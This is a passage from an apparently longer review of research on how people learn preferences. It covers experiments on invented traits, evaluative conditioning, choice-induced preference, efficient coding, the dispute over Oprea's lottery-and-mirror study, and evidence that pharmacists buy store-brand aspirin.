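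For some participants, Melb barely predicted a good date: good dates had an average Melb of 7 and bad ones 6. For others, it was a strong predictor, with averages of 9 and 4. This second group soon began to choose by Melb, accepting dates with an average of about 8.5 and refusing ones with an average of 4.3. When participants later rated how much they valued Melb in a romantic partner, from 1 to 9, the second group averaged 7.85 and the first 4.48. The difference, 1.69 standard deviations, is very large for a psychology experiment.

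A few minutes of payoffs can therefore lead people to say they prefer a feature they had never heard of. But participants may only have been reporting that Melb won points. To find out whether they had come to like it, Eastwick and colleagues would have had to stop awarding points for Melb and see whether participants still wanted it.

A second trait made people less accurate. When the stick figures also varied in Flobe, the power to float, the gap between the two groups shrank from about 3.4 points to 1.7. In another experiment, the good dates always had 3 units more Melb than the bad ones, but the average amount of Melb at the party varied. With Flobe present, people valued Melb at 7.10 when it was plentiful and 6.27 when it was scarce, although it predicted good dates equally well in both cases. Without Flobe, they did not value Melb more when it was plentiful. A further experiment gave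 some support to the idea that people were comparing the amount of Melb with the amount of Flobe.

#### The faces with Reditry

The average quality of what people encounter can also distort their idea of what they like. In *Summarized Attribute Preferences Have Unique Antecedents and Consequences*, da Silva Frost, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed a series of 24 women's faces to 94 people who were mainly attracted to women. Each face had a number beside it for its "Reditry", which measured how babyfaced it was. The researchers did not tell participants what Reditry meant, so that they would have no existing opinion of the trait. Participants rated their romantic interest in each face from −4 to 4, and then rated how much they liked Reditry in a partner.

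One group saw faces that earlier raters had found more likeable. The researchers chose the two sets so that likeability rose with babyfacedness to the same degree in both, as the shopper's ratings did with redness in the two shops. Participants' functional preferences were therefore about the same in the two groups. But those who had seen the more likeable faces rated Reditry 0.18 on average, while the others rated it −0.89. The difference is 0.60 standard deviations, though with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 1.01 standard deviations.

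Similarly, when people judge whether a chemical helps bacteria survive, they tend to think it helps more if most of the bacteria would survive without it, even when it makes the same difference. The first study's result had another possible explanation. Participants liked babyfaced women more, so the group with the more likeable faces saw more faces that were both attractive and high in Reditry, and may have noticed those in particular. In Study 2, da Silva Frost and colleagues showed 167 participants men's faces, for which babyfacedness and likeability were almost unrelated. The groups' average answers still differed, at −0.34 and −1.00, but the effect was smaller, at 0.34 standard deviations.

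Nobody rewarded these participants for choosing babyfaced people, and any liking they had for such faces may have existed before the studies. The studies show how people form beliefs about what they like, which may not be how they came to like it.

Across Studies 1 to 3 and a supplementary study, with 1,046 people in all, the correlation between functional and summarized preferences for Reditry was only 0.12. It was this low partly because 24 or 40 faces are too few to measure one person's functional preference well. The reliability of the functional measure, which would be 1 if the measure were perfect, never rose above 0.52. If it was about 0.5, and the reliability of the summarized measure was about 0.9, the correlation without measurement error would still be only about 0.18. Study 4 used familiar traits and 100 photographs from real dating profiles. Its functional measure was much more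 reliable, but the correlations were still only 0.18 for intelligence and 0.08 for confidence.

#### What each kind of preference predicts

If the two are nearly unrelated, it matters which one guides people's choices. In Studies 2 to 4, da Silva Frost and colleagues asked participants about joining dating websites. They described one kind of site in words, as offering partners in the top 30 per cent for a trait. In Studies 3 and 4, participants also chose between two sites after seeing six photographs from each. In Study 3, for example, the members of one site looked more babyfaced than those of the other but were equally attractive.

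The table shows the correlation between each kind of preference and interest in a site whose members were high in the trait. The statistical models differed somewhat between studies, so comparisons within a row are clearest.

| Study and trait | Described site: summarized | Described site: functional | Sampled site: summarized | Sampled site: functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Reditry (167 people) | 0.53 | 0.10 | not measured | not measured |
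| 3, Reditry (570 people) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 4, intelligence (555 people) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 4, confidence (555 people) | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

Summarized preferences predicted interest in a site that people had only read about, while functional preferences better predicted choices between sites they had sampled. The evidence on sampled sites comes mainly from Study 4. In Study 3, functional preferences predicted the sampled choice only weakly, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.02 was not statistically significant.

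The first half of the pattern is less surprising because the two questions are so similar. Asking people whether they find Reditry desirable in a partner is much like asking whether they would join a site for partners high in Reditry, so people who want to be consistent will give similar answers. Da Silva Frost and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but point out that older theories of attitudes would have treated the two kinds of preference as interchangeable. They suggest, but did not test, that people may enter a situation because they think they will like it and then enjoy it no more than the alternatives.

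These results mean that asking people which features they like, and then looking for the rewards that went with those features, is an imperfect test of the learned-proxy account, because it partly measures how pleasant the surroundings were. How people's liking varies from case to case is better evidence, if there are enough cases. The problem may be smaller for food than for people. Da Silva Frost and colleagues cite work finding that the two kinds of preference agree better for simple things such as juices, and hardly at all for people participants have met face to face.

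### Liking through pairing

In evaluative conditioning, experimenters show people something neutral together with something they already like or dislike, then check whether their liking for the neutral thing changes. For example, a photograph of a stranger might appear several times beside a picture of a puppy. Participants don't have to choose or win anything, unlike the players who went on dates for points. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2010) pooled 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, so a moderate change in liking is well established. The effect was smaller after people had repeatedly seen the neutral thing on its own, much as a cached value should shrink when the reward stops.

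The evidence is less clear on whether people have to notice the pairing. In a well-known experiment by Michael Olson and Russell Fazio (2001), participants looked for particular targets in a stream of images. Among the other images, one Pokémon character kept appearing with pleasant words and pictures and another with unpleasant ones. Participants came to prefer the first character, apparently without noticing the pairings. Tal Moran and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 1,478 people. They found the effect when they used the original criterion to exclude people who had noticed the pairings, but not when they used any of three other criteria. Hofmann's group had also found larger effects in people who knew which items had been paired.

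The learned-proxy account allows for people noticing what they learn. Someone could notice that red tomatoes taste better, come to like redness, and later forget why. But if the effect in these experiments depends on awareness, some participants may be working out what the experimenter expects, or reasoning that things that appear together have something in common.

Some of these likings also behave as if people infer them from a remembered link rather than store them as cached values. Eva Walther and colleagues (2009) paired neutral faces with faces that participants liked or disliked, then changed participants' opinions of the liked and disliked faces. Opinions of the neutral faces shifted too, although participants had not seen them paired with anything new. We would not expect this shift if participants had cached a value for each neutral face.

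Evaluative conditioning is closer to what Gay and Hartley called association than to estimating a target, because a photograph of a puppy gives no information about the character of a stranger in the next photograph. A defender of the view that people are estimating a target can answer that good things tend to occur together in ordinary life, and that participants are applying a sound habit where it doesn't work. This may be right, but the target is then much vaguer than the taste of a tomato.

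### Familiarity

People can come to like something just because they have seen it before, which is called the mere exposure effect. Robert Zajonc (1968) showed people invented words, characters that resembled Chinese ones and yearbook photographs, some once and others up to 25 times. People gave more favourable ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Robert Bornstein (1989) later pooled more than 200 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Nothing good had followed the words or faces, so people had no reward to learn from under the simple rule.

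Zajonc later suggested that an encounter in which nothing bad happens is a kind of reward. On that view, familiarity is a cue to safety, and people may have inherited a tendency to treat it as one. This is plausible, since an animal that has survived twenty encounters with something has some evidence that it is safe. But the suggestion makes the account harder to test, because any uneventful encounter now counts as a reward. Repetition can also eventually make people like a thing less. An estimate of safety should level off after many harmless encounters rather than fall, so boredom or something like it must also play a part.

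### Liking what one has chosen

People also seem to like an option more after choosing it. In an experiment by Jack Brehm (1956), women rated household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower, even though they had used neither in the meantime. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they gave up, and reduce this discomfort by changing their opinion.

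Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) objected that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for a toaster and 5 for an iron, and each rating she gives is randomly too high or too low by 1. She happens to rate both at 6, so the experimenter offers her a choice between them. She takes the toaster because she likes it more. On average, her second ratings will be 7 and 5, a gap of 2 between items she first rated the same. Her choice reflected an existing preference that random errors had hidden in her first ratings.

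Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. Their ratings also spread apart in the direction of the later choice, even though they hadn't made it yet. Later researchers therefore compared people who chose between the two ratings with people who chose after both. In a meta-analysis of 43 studies that avoided the statistical problem, Hadar Enisman and colleagues (2021) found that choosing still changed preferences by about 0.40 standard deviations, so the problem explains only part of the effect.

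Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) designed an experiment in which people's choices could not reveal an existing preference. They told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read, but showed them only meaningless symbols. Afterwards, participants rated the destination they had supposedly chosen more highly than before, but not when a computer had made the choice. Since they could not have chosen the destination for its merits, the act of choosing seems to have made them like it more.

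The same problem affects a study of young children and capuchin monkeys, which Srivastava and Schrater (2015) describe in *Learning What to Want*. Egan and colleagues found three colours of sticker or sweet that each child or monkey seemed to like equally. Those that then chose green over red, for example, tended to choose blue over red as well, as though rejecting red had made it less attractive. Chen pointed out that slight preferences the first test was too coarse to detect would give much the same result. Three of the six possible orders of preference put green above red (green, red, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, green, red), and two of these three also put blue above red. If all the orders are equally likely, they should choose blue over red two thirds of the time without any change in liking. Egan and colleagues later used blind choices with children and monkeys and still found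 an effect.

The learned-proxy account has to explain these findings, because people came to like an option without learning to like it from experience of it. One reply is that people's past choices are usually good evidence of what they like, so having chosen something can itself serve as a cue. Someone who notices that she owns three red coats can reasonably conclude that she likes red, and she may likewise conclude that she likes something she actually chose blind.

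### Preferences learned from past choices

Srivastava and Schrater build a model of preference from past choices. They argue that most models of learning assume what they should explain, because they give each option a numerical reward from the start. The rule in the first section, for example, takes a tomato's score of 10 as an input. Their model uses no measure of utility. It assumes that a person remembers only which options were available in a given situation and which of them were acceptable. The model treats an option she picked as acceptable even if she picked it because it was the nearest or because someone asked her to.

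When she faces a new set of options o, she looks back over the contexts c that she remembers. How desirable she finds option x is a weighted average:

desirability of x = Σ p(r | x, c) × p(x | c) × p(c | o) ÷ Σ p(x | c) × p(c | o)

The sums run over all the contexts, and each probability has a simple meaning:

- p(r | x, c) is how often x was acceptable in context c.
- p(x | c) is how likely x is to be available in that context.
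- p(c | o) is how strongly the present options remind her of it.

The main example is a diner who prefers salmon to steak until he hears that the restaurant also serves frog legs, and then orders steak. No fixed ranking of salmon and steak can explain this. Suppose he has learned that salmon is acceptable 70 per cent of the time in ordinary restaurants and steak 30 per cent, but that the figures are reversed in good ones. Both dishes are always available. If p is the probability that he is in an ordinary restaurant, salmon scores 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) and steak scores 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). The frog legs suggest a skilled chef. If they lower p to 0.3, salmon scores 0.42 and steak 0.58, so he changes his order.

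The diner is using the menu as a cue to the quality of the kitchen, which he can't observe. This fits the claim that intuitions of value are learned estimates, but the estimate applies to a dish in a setting, not to the dish alone.

Srivastava and Schrater also prove that such a person will behave as if she had an ordinary utility function under three conditions. Her preferences must not vary between contexts, and they must be transitive: if she prefers salmon to steak and steak to chicken, she must prefer salmon to chicken. She must also have seen salmon without steak in as many contexts as steak without salmon. Economists' experiments often satisfy this last condition, because participants see all the options equally often. It often fails in ordinary life, for instance when people on low incomes rarely come across luxury goods.

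According to a rival theory, people have a stable preference for each option and merely learn more about the options from a longer menu. If the diner learned something lasting about salmon and steak from seeing frog legs on the menu, he should stay with steak when he next sees a menu with only those two dishes. Srivastava and Schrater predict that he will go back to salmon, and argue that their view fits evidence that experimenters can repeatedly produce such reversals in the same people.

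They also find support in gambling experiments, where people often prefer options that win more frequently to options that pay more on average. They cite work by Palmer and Schloss, who found that people's liking for colours follows their liking for the objects they have seen in those colours. That finding fits the learned-proxy account equally well, because it closely resembles the case of a shopper who comes to like redness through tomatoes.

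A model that only counts how often something was acceptable can't distinguish a 10 per cent chance of $20 from a 10 per cent chance of $20,000 when the alternative is $1 for certain. In *Magnitude-sensitive preference formation*, Srivastava, Vul and Schrater added sums of money to the model by assuming that people have learned to prefer larger amounts and that they come across small amounts more often than large ones. The value of a sum then depends on how many of the amounts a person has met are smaller. An extra $10 moves her past many familiar amounts if she starts from $5 but very few if she starts from $5,000, so it adds less value at $5,000. The declining value of each extra dollar therefore follows from the amounts she has seen, without a separate assumption about pleasure.

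The model has been better at explaining known effects than at predicting new ones. In the diner's case, Srivastava and Schrater set the preferences for each kind of restaurant by hand, and they accept that much of the explanation lies in such background assumptions. They also assume that people judge probabilities accurately, which people often don't. Taken literally, the model implies that someone choosing her route to work for the two-thousandth time consults all 1,999 previous journeys, but familiar choices are quicker and easier than new ones.

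Like other accounts of learned preference, the model needs a starting point. Srivastava and Schrater say that even an infant recognizes a vaccine injection as unpleasant, and that parents and other people teach her which less obvious things are acceptable.

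## Experiments on imprecise perception and choice

Someone who turns down a good gamble may dislike risk, or she may have misjudged what the gamble is worth. Economists have usually treated such choices as evidence of preferences, but many now suspect they reflect mistakes. Enke (2024), in *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, classified the behavioural papers that five leading economics journals published between 2000 and 2023. The share of these papers about limits on individual decision making doubled over that period, rising by 20 percentage points. If some apparent preferences are errors in perceiving or adding up the options, theories of preference, including the learned-proxy account, don't have to explain them.

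### Features that are hard to judge alone

In an experiment much like the one with ice cream, Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the small dictionary or $20 for the large one. People who saw both offered $19 for the small one and $27 for the large one.

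Hsee's explanation is that hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a defect. Seeing both dictionaries makes the number of entries easy to judge, so people give it more weight. In another study, he described CD players by their total harmonic distortion, a measure of sound quality that means little to most people. Valuations again reversed between separate and joint evaluation, but not when he told people the best and worst figures on the market. So people can judge a feature without a second option to compare if they know the range of values it can take.

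A feature can therefore matter to a person and still have little effect on her choice. A shopper who wants sweet tomatoes may know that sugar makes them sweet and still ignore a label giving their sugar content until she has seen enough labels to know which figures are high.

Joint evaluation can also mislead people. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) argued that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much the difference will affect them later, when they live with only one. A buyer may pay extra for a slightly sharper television because she can see the difference in the shop, then never notice it at home.

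### Answering an easier question

People who cannot judge a feature may judge something else in its place. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002) called this attribute substitution and used it to explain many errors of judgement. The case of the early reader's grades is an example. They thought substitution happens when the attribute is hard to assess, a related one comes easily to mind, and the person doesn't notice the switch.

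One of their examples is a survey that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The correlation between the answers was negligible when the happiness question came first, but 0.66 when the dating question came first. Thinking about dates brought up the students' feelings about that part of their lives, and they apparently used those feelings to judge how happy they were overall.

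Substitution can also affect how people value things. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman and Frederick suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and turn the strength of their feeling into a sum of money. The number of birds barely changes this image.

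Nobody had to pay in this survey, so some people may have named a sum only to show that they cared about birds. But if Kahneman and Frederick are right, the answers don't measure how much people value each bird. An economist who read them that way would conclude that people value a bird at about 4 cents when 2,000 are in danger and at about one hundredth of that when 200,000 are.

### Why people are most sensitive to familiar values

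Hsee's participants could use a number once they knew the usual range. Efficient coding theory explains why the brain might depend on the usual range even for familiar quantities such as money. *Resource-rational decision making* (Bhui, Lai and Gershman, 2021) describes the brain as a channel of limited capacity. It can tell only a limited number of values apart, so it should make its finest distinctions among the values that occur most often.

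In a simple version of the theory, the best internal response to a value x is

r(x) = F(x)

where F(x) is the share of the values a person has met that are no higher than x. Suppose tomato prices at a shopper's usual market are normally distributed around $3 with a standard deviation of 50 cents. A price of $3 gives a response of 0.50 and a price of $3.25 gives 0.69, so she easily notices the difference of 0.19. Prices of $4.50 and $4.75 give responses of 0.999 and almost 1. They also differ by 25 cents, but both just seem expensive to her. If she moves to a city where the average is $4.50 and her responses adapt, she will notice the difference between $4.50 and $4.75 as easily as she once noticed the one between $3 and $3.25.

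The resulting curve is a smooth S, like the one that determines what Rayo and Becker's forager feels, but this one determines what the shopper can distinguish. Bhui and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less sensitive to differences between values far from those they were used to, and when values varied more widely. They also point out that a person could approximate the curve without calculating anything, by recalling a few past prices and noting how many were lower than the current one.

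### Small gambles and imprecise numbers

According to standard economic theory, people avoid risk because each extra dollar is worth less to them as they get richer. A few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth, so people should be almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are that small, but in experiments they still avoid it. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) proposed that they do so because they perceive the amounts imprecisely.

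In their experiment, 20 people made more than 400 choices each between a sure sum C and a 58 per cent chance of a larger sum X. In the model, a person has only a noisy sense of how large each sum is. To allow for this noise, she moves her estimate of each sum towards the amounts she usually sees, much as the novice moved her estimate of a tomato towards the average. Let β, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that she gives to her own reading of a sum on a logarithmic scale. The noisier her readings, the lower β is. If X and C come from the same general range, she will be equally likely to choose either option when

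X / C = (1/p)^(1/β)

where p is the chance of winning. Someone who perceived the sums perfectly and wanted the highest average payoff would take the gamble whenever X was more than 1/0.58, or 1.72, times as large as C. If β is 0.8, the gamble becomes attractive only when X is 1.98 times as large. She will usually turn down a 58 per cent chance of $19 in favour of a sure $10, although the gamble pays $11.02 on average. She has no dislike of risk. She discounts the apparent gap between $10 and $19 because her readings are unreliable, and given those readings, this policy earns her the most money.

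As the model predicts, participants' choices depended on the ratio of the two sums and not on their absolute size. This result alone is weak evidence of imprecision, because a person who perceived the sums perfectly but valued $x at x^β would have the same threshold. Stronger evidence is that participants whose choices were noisier also appeared more averse to risk. An ordinary theory of tastes does not predict that link, although the sample of 20 people was small.

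Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin (2022) tested efficient coding by changing which payoffs people were used to. Participants again chose between gambles and sure sums, with payoffs that varied widely in one condition and fell within a narrow range in another. When the two conditions offered similar choices, participants responded more strongly to differences in payoff if they were used to the narrow range. In a separate task, participants had to say quickly whether a number was larger or smaller than a reference number. They were faster and more accurate with numbers from a range they had seen often. Because this task involves no risk, the result supports the idea that experience had changed how well people perceived the numbers rather than how much they liked gambling.

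*Endogenous Risk Attitudes* (Netzer, Robson and colleagues, 2022) shows why people might still care about risk after studying a gamble for a long time. If imprecision were the whole explanation, enough study should make them indifferent to it. The paper compares a decision maker to an engineer reading a meter. Suppose the needle shows the square root of the input, and the input switches between 0 and 100, so the needle switches between 0 and 10. If the engineer knows that the input varies, she converts each reading back and gets the correct average of 50. If she thinks the input is constant and blames the movement on a shaky needle, she averages the readings to get 5 and concludes that the input is 25, however many readings she takes.

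A person who treats a risky option as if it had one fixed value makes the same error, and appears to dislike risk no matter how much information she has. In Netzer and colleagues' model, the effect is weaker when she expects large risks or has more time to gather information. A financial expert who understands an asset's risks would avoid the error, but she could make it with a new kind of asset if her picture of the possible outcomes is too simple.

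### Values learned from one set of options

Participants in the experiments on gambles could read every payoff on the screen, but those studied by Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had to learn what each option was worth. In their 2021 study, 800 people took part in eight variants of a game in which they earned points by choosing between two symbols, which came in fixed pairs. In some pairs, one symbol gave 10 points 75% of the time and the other gave 10 points 25% of the time. Other pairs had the same probabilities but gave only 1 point.

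Participants then chose between symbols from different pairs. When offered the better symbol of a 1-point pair, worth 0.75 points on average, and the worse symbol of a 10-point pair, worth 2.5, they tended to choose the one worth 0.75.

The simple learning rule can produce this mistake if people learn from a rescaled reward:

rescaled reward = (reward − lowest reward in the pair) / (highest reward in the pair − lowest reward in the pair)

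After rescaling, a win counts as 1 whether it is worth 1 point or 10. The better symbol of the small pair therefore gets a stored value of 0.75 and the worse symbol of the large pair gets 0.25, although the worse symbol of the large pair earns more than three times as many points. Rescaling makes it easier to tell the symbols within a pair apart, which was all people had to do at first. Bavard and her colleagues also found that making the first stage easier led to more mistakes in the new pairs, because people could learn the range of rewards better.

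These mistakes show that a cached value may not measure the target on a fixed scale. If a shopper has always bought red tomatoes at a poor stall and striped ones at an excellent stall, she may prefer the best red tomato to the worst striped one, even if the striped one is better. She has no reason to doubt this preference until someone puts the two side by side.

### Lotteries without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tested whether people's apparent attitudes to risk have anything to do with risk. He showed participants descriptions of 100 boxes. In one task, for example, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the version Oprea calls a mirror, she would receive the total of all the boxes divided by 100. The mirror pays exactly $22.50, so anyone who would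 trade it for less loses money.

The lotteries came from research on prospect theory, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. People in such studies typically show a fourfold pattern. They pay too much for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large one. They also pay too much to escape a small chance of a loss and too little to escape a large one. Prospect theory describes this as probability weighting, meaning that people act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. The theory also includes loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

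Oprea measured valuations with price lists, in which a participant compares the boxes with sure amounts that rise a dollar at a time. The main experiment had 184 participants, who valued both lotteries and mirrors in random order, and other versions of the experiment brought the total to 673. The fourfold pattern was on average 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a participant's lottery and mirror valuations was zero.

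To measure loss aversion, Oprea asked how large a gain had to be before people would accept it along with an equally likely loss of $10 or $15. A mirror whose gain is larger than its loss always makes money, so people should accept it. For example, a mirror with a gain of $16 and a loss of $10 pays a sure $3. On average, people demanded gains roughly one and a half to two times the loss in the lotteries and nearly as much in the mirrors, where loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong.

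People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62). Oprea classified 82 per cent as showing the patterns in mirrors and only 14 per cent as showing them in lotteries alone. He concludes that the patterns come largely from the complexity of the task, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what the boxes are worth.

Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because the results hardly changed when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100. When he ran the experiment with 113 students and multiplied the payments by five, the fourfold pattern was weaker for both lotteries and mirrors. The pattern was 82 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong. Changing how people stated their valuations affected the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, which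 would be surprising if people were reporting a settled taste.

### Were the participants confused?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025). They think the experiment confused participants, and Simonsohn explains their argument on the research-methods blog Data Colada. Three quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror equalled its payoff, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory.

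Simonsohn also counted people who gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent share or chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent one. They made up 21 per cent of participants in Oprea's data, against about 3 per cent in earlier studies. Even among the participants with no comprehension errors, 12.4 per cent gave incoherent answers.

Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern because they tend to fall near the middle of the price list. Suppose 70 per cent of people give the correct value of a mirror and the other 30 per cent pick a sum at random between nothing and the full $25:

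| Mirror | Correct value | Average answer | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of a $25 gain | $2.50 | $5.50 | Seeks risk |
| 90% of a $25 gain | $22.50 | $19.50 | Avoids risk |
| 10% of a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$5.50 | Avoids risk |
| 90% of a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$19.50 | Seeks risk |

The averages show all four parts of the pattern, although nobody in the example has any attitude to risk.

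Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still differed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, and their correlation with lottery valuations was about as strong as before. He adds that he wrote the questions to teach people the rules, not to test them. Participants had to correct each mistake before going on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. Only 10 per cent consistently answered the relevant mirror questions as though a mirror were a lottery.

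This is a good reason not to count everyone who made an error as confused throughout, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that people were careless. Oprea notes that about 75 per cent of the deviations from the correct value were in the direction prospect theory predicts. But entirely random answers to the eight tasks of the fourfold pattern would put about 82 per cent of deviations in that direction, because the price list extends much further above $2.50 than below it. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, since someone who answers carelessly in one half of the experiment will probably do so in the other.

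Oprea can accept some of this. He thinks people avoid the effort of valuing the boxes properly and fall back on rough methods, and he found that hasty and inconsistent participants showed the patterns most strongly. The disagreement is about whether people are this careless with lotteries in general or only were in his experiment. Simonsohn points to the much lower rate of incoherence in earlier studies, which makes it hard to generalize from Oprea's participants.

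Another comment, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, tests the method of valuation. It reports that 55 per cent of subjects put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10 boxes of $25, and that the other subjects' valuations of mirrors were much closer to the correct amounts. This rate is much higher than Simonsohn's, presumably because the two comments count different answers or different people.

Researchers can avoid the price list by offering a direct choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10 per cent chance of $25. Random answers would then push the results towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Wu found that people were more risk seeking for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors. However, only half of his participants took the 10 per cent lottery. Ferdinand Vieider, whose follow-up Oprea cites, found that people made almost the same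 choices with mirrors as with lotteries.

In his *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denies that he wants to replace prospect theory with complexity. He regards prospect theory as a description of what people do, and asks whether that behavior reflects their tastes or their mistakes. He acknowledges that even if every mirror valuation was a considered answer, some of the lottery pattern could still come from real attitudes to risk. People who thought they had probably chosen badly showed the patterns more strongly. That suggests mistakes but doesn't settle the question, because, as Enke and Graeber point out in *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, someone can be unsure of her best decision because she is unsure what she wants, as well as because she can't work out how to get it.

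### Hard comparisons and familiar categories

Oprea doesn't say exactly what makes an option complex. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose that comparisons are hard when the options have large advantages and disadvantages that nearly cancel out. They measure ease of comparison by dividing the difference in overall value by the sum of the absolute differences on each feature.

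Take three of their phone plans, and suppose a household uses 12 gigabytes a month:

- Plan A costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte, or $52.40 in total.
- Plan B costs $10.95 plus $4.45 per gigabyte, or $64.35.
- Plan C costs $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte, or $51.20.

Plan A costs $11.95 less than plan B. The plans differ by 5 cents in the monthly fee and $12 in usage charges, so the ratio of the net saving to the sum of the differences is 11.95/12.05, or 0.99, and the choice is easy. Plan C saves more, $13.15, but its fee is $21.05 higher and its usage charges are $34.20 lower. The ratio is 13.15/55.25, or 0.24, so more people should get this choice wrong.

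In experiments where researchers fixed the value of each feature, people made more than four times as many errors on the lowest-ratio comparisons as on the highest-ratio ones. Carelessness would not explain this, because a careless person should make errors at about the same rate on easy and hard comparisons.

Shubatt and Yang also predict that hard comparisons will pull valuations towards the middle of a price list. Someone who values a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $5 seems to give the small chance too much weight. If the experimenter instead asks what chance of $25 would be as good as a sure $2.50, the same pull might lead her to say 20 per cent, so that she seems to give small chances too little weight. When they asked the question the second way, probability weighting did reverse, which a fixed taste for long odds can't explain. They found a similar reversal in how people value delayed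 payments.

People may also disagree because they attend to different features of the same options. *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a person first fits a decision into a familiar category and then attends to the features that usually matter in that category. For example, a shopper thinks about the quality of a jar of jam if fancy packaging makes it look like a treat, but about its price if it looks like a staple.

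In their model, the perceived value of a feature moves towards its average across the options as attention falls. Suppose two jams cost $3 and $9, and the shopper gives price a quarter of her full attention. She treats them as if they cost $5.25 and $6.75, so the $6 difference feels like $1.50. Someone who grew up poor may have learned to judge most choices by price, and may keep doing so after she becomes rich.

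This helps with the problem of cues that Felin and colleagues raised, since it gives a reason why two shoppers looking at the same tomatoes notice different things. It also offers another explanation of Oprea's result. People who see a set of boxes as something to consume think about the $25 and neglect how many boxes contain it, whether that number represents a chance or a share. So far the theory mostly explains known puzzles, and to predict a particular person's choice, a researcher has to find out which categories that person has learned.

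### What imprecision leaves unexplained

Oprea has to assume that his participants want more money before he can call $20 a mistaken valuation of a mirror that pays $22.50. Khaw, Li and Woodford assume the same of people choosing between gambles, and Bavard and her colleagues assume that their players want points. None of these experiments explains why people want money or points. Likewise, a shopper's imprecise perception of sweetness might explain why she sometimes picks the less sweet of two tomatoes, but not why she wants a sweet one.

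The findings therefore give little support to the strong version of the learned-proxy account. They suggest that people often fail to get what they want, which is compatible with almost any view of where those wants come from. Enke thinks that much of the behaviour once attributed to preferences is really error, but he has little doubt that many of the patterns economists have found reflect genuine preferences.

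The findings make it harder to test whether people learn their preferences. If a shopper starts choosing redder tomatoes more reliably after a month at the market, she may have come to like redness, or she may have become better at telling shades of red apart. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving her two tomatoes whose colours she could easily distinguish from the start. If she was indifferent between them before and now prefers the redder one, better colour perception alone cannot explain the change.

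## Evidence from shoppers, migrants and experts

In most of the experiments so far, people learned about a feature in one short session, and the researchers decided what counted as a good outcome. Shopping and savings records cover years of choices that people made with their own money. Economists can use these records to test two predictions of the learned-proxy account. The first is that people who know more about a target should rely less on a proxy for it. The second is that people who grew up with different brands, or at better or worse times for investors, should choose differently years later, even when they face the same options.

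### Pharmacists and headache pills

In 2013, the website of CVS, an American pharmacy chain, sold 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin for $6.29 and 100 tablets of CVS's own aspirin for $1.99. The dose, directions and active ingredient were the same. A buyer who can't see how well a pill will work can still recognize a familiar name. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) examined whether people who know more about medicines are less willing to pay for the name.

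The researchers used data on the purchases that 125,114 American households scanned at home for Nielsen, a market research company, between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed many of these households about their occupations. In a second survey, people had to pick out the active ingredients of five national brands. The average respondent got 59 per cent right, and pharmacists got 89 per cent.

National brands made up 26 per cent of the headache pills that the average household bought, but 8.5 per cent in households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping. Even that may overstate how often pharmacists choose national brands, since the store's version sometimes runs out and other members of the household also buy pills.

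Richer people buy fewer store brands, so the researchers controlled for income, along with education, age, race, home ownership and household make-up. They compared only pills with the same active ingredient, form and formula, bought from the same chain in the same market and quarter. Pharmacists and physicians still chose the store brand 15 percentage points more often than shoppers outside health care, and other health workers chose it 8 points more often. Lawyers, who are also highly educated, bought fewer store brands than pharmacists, physicians or nurses.

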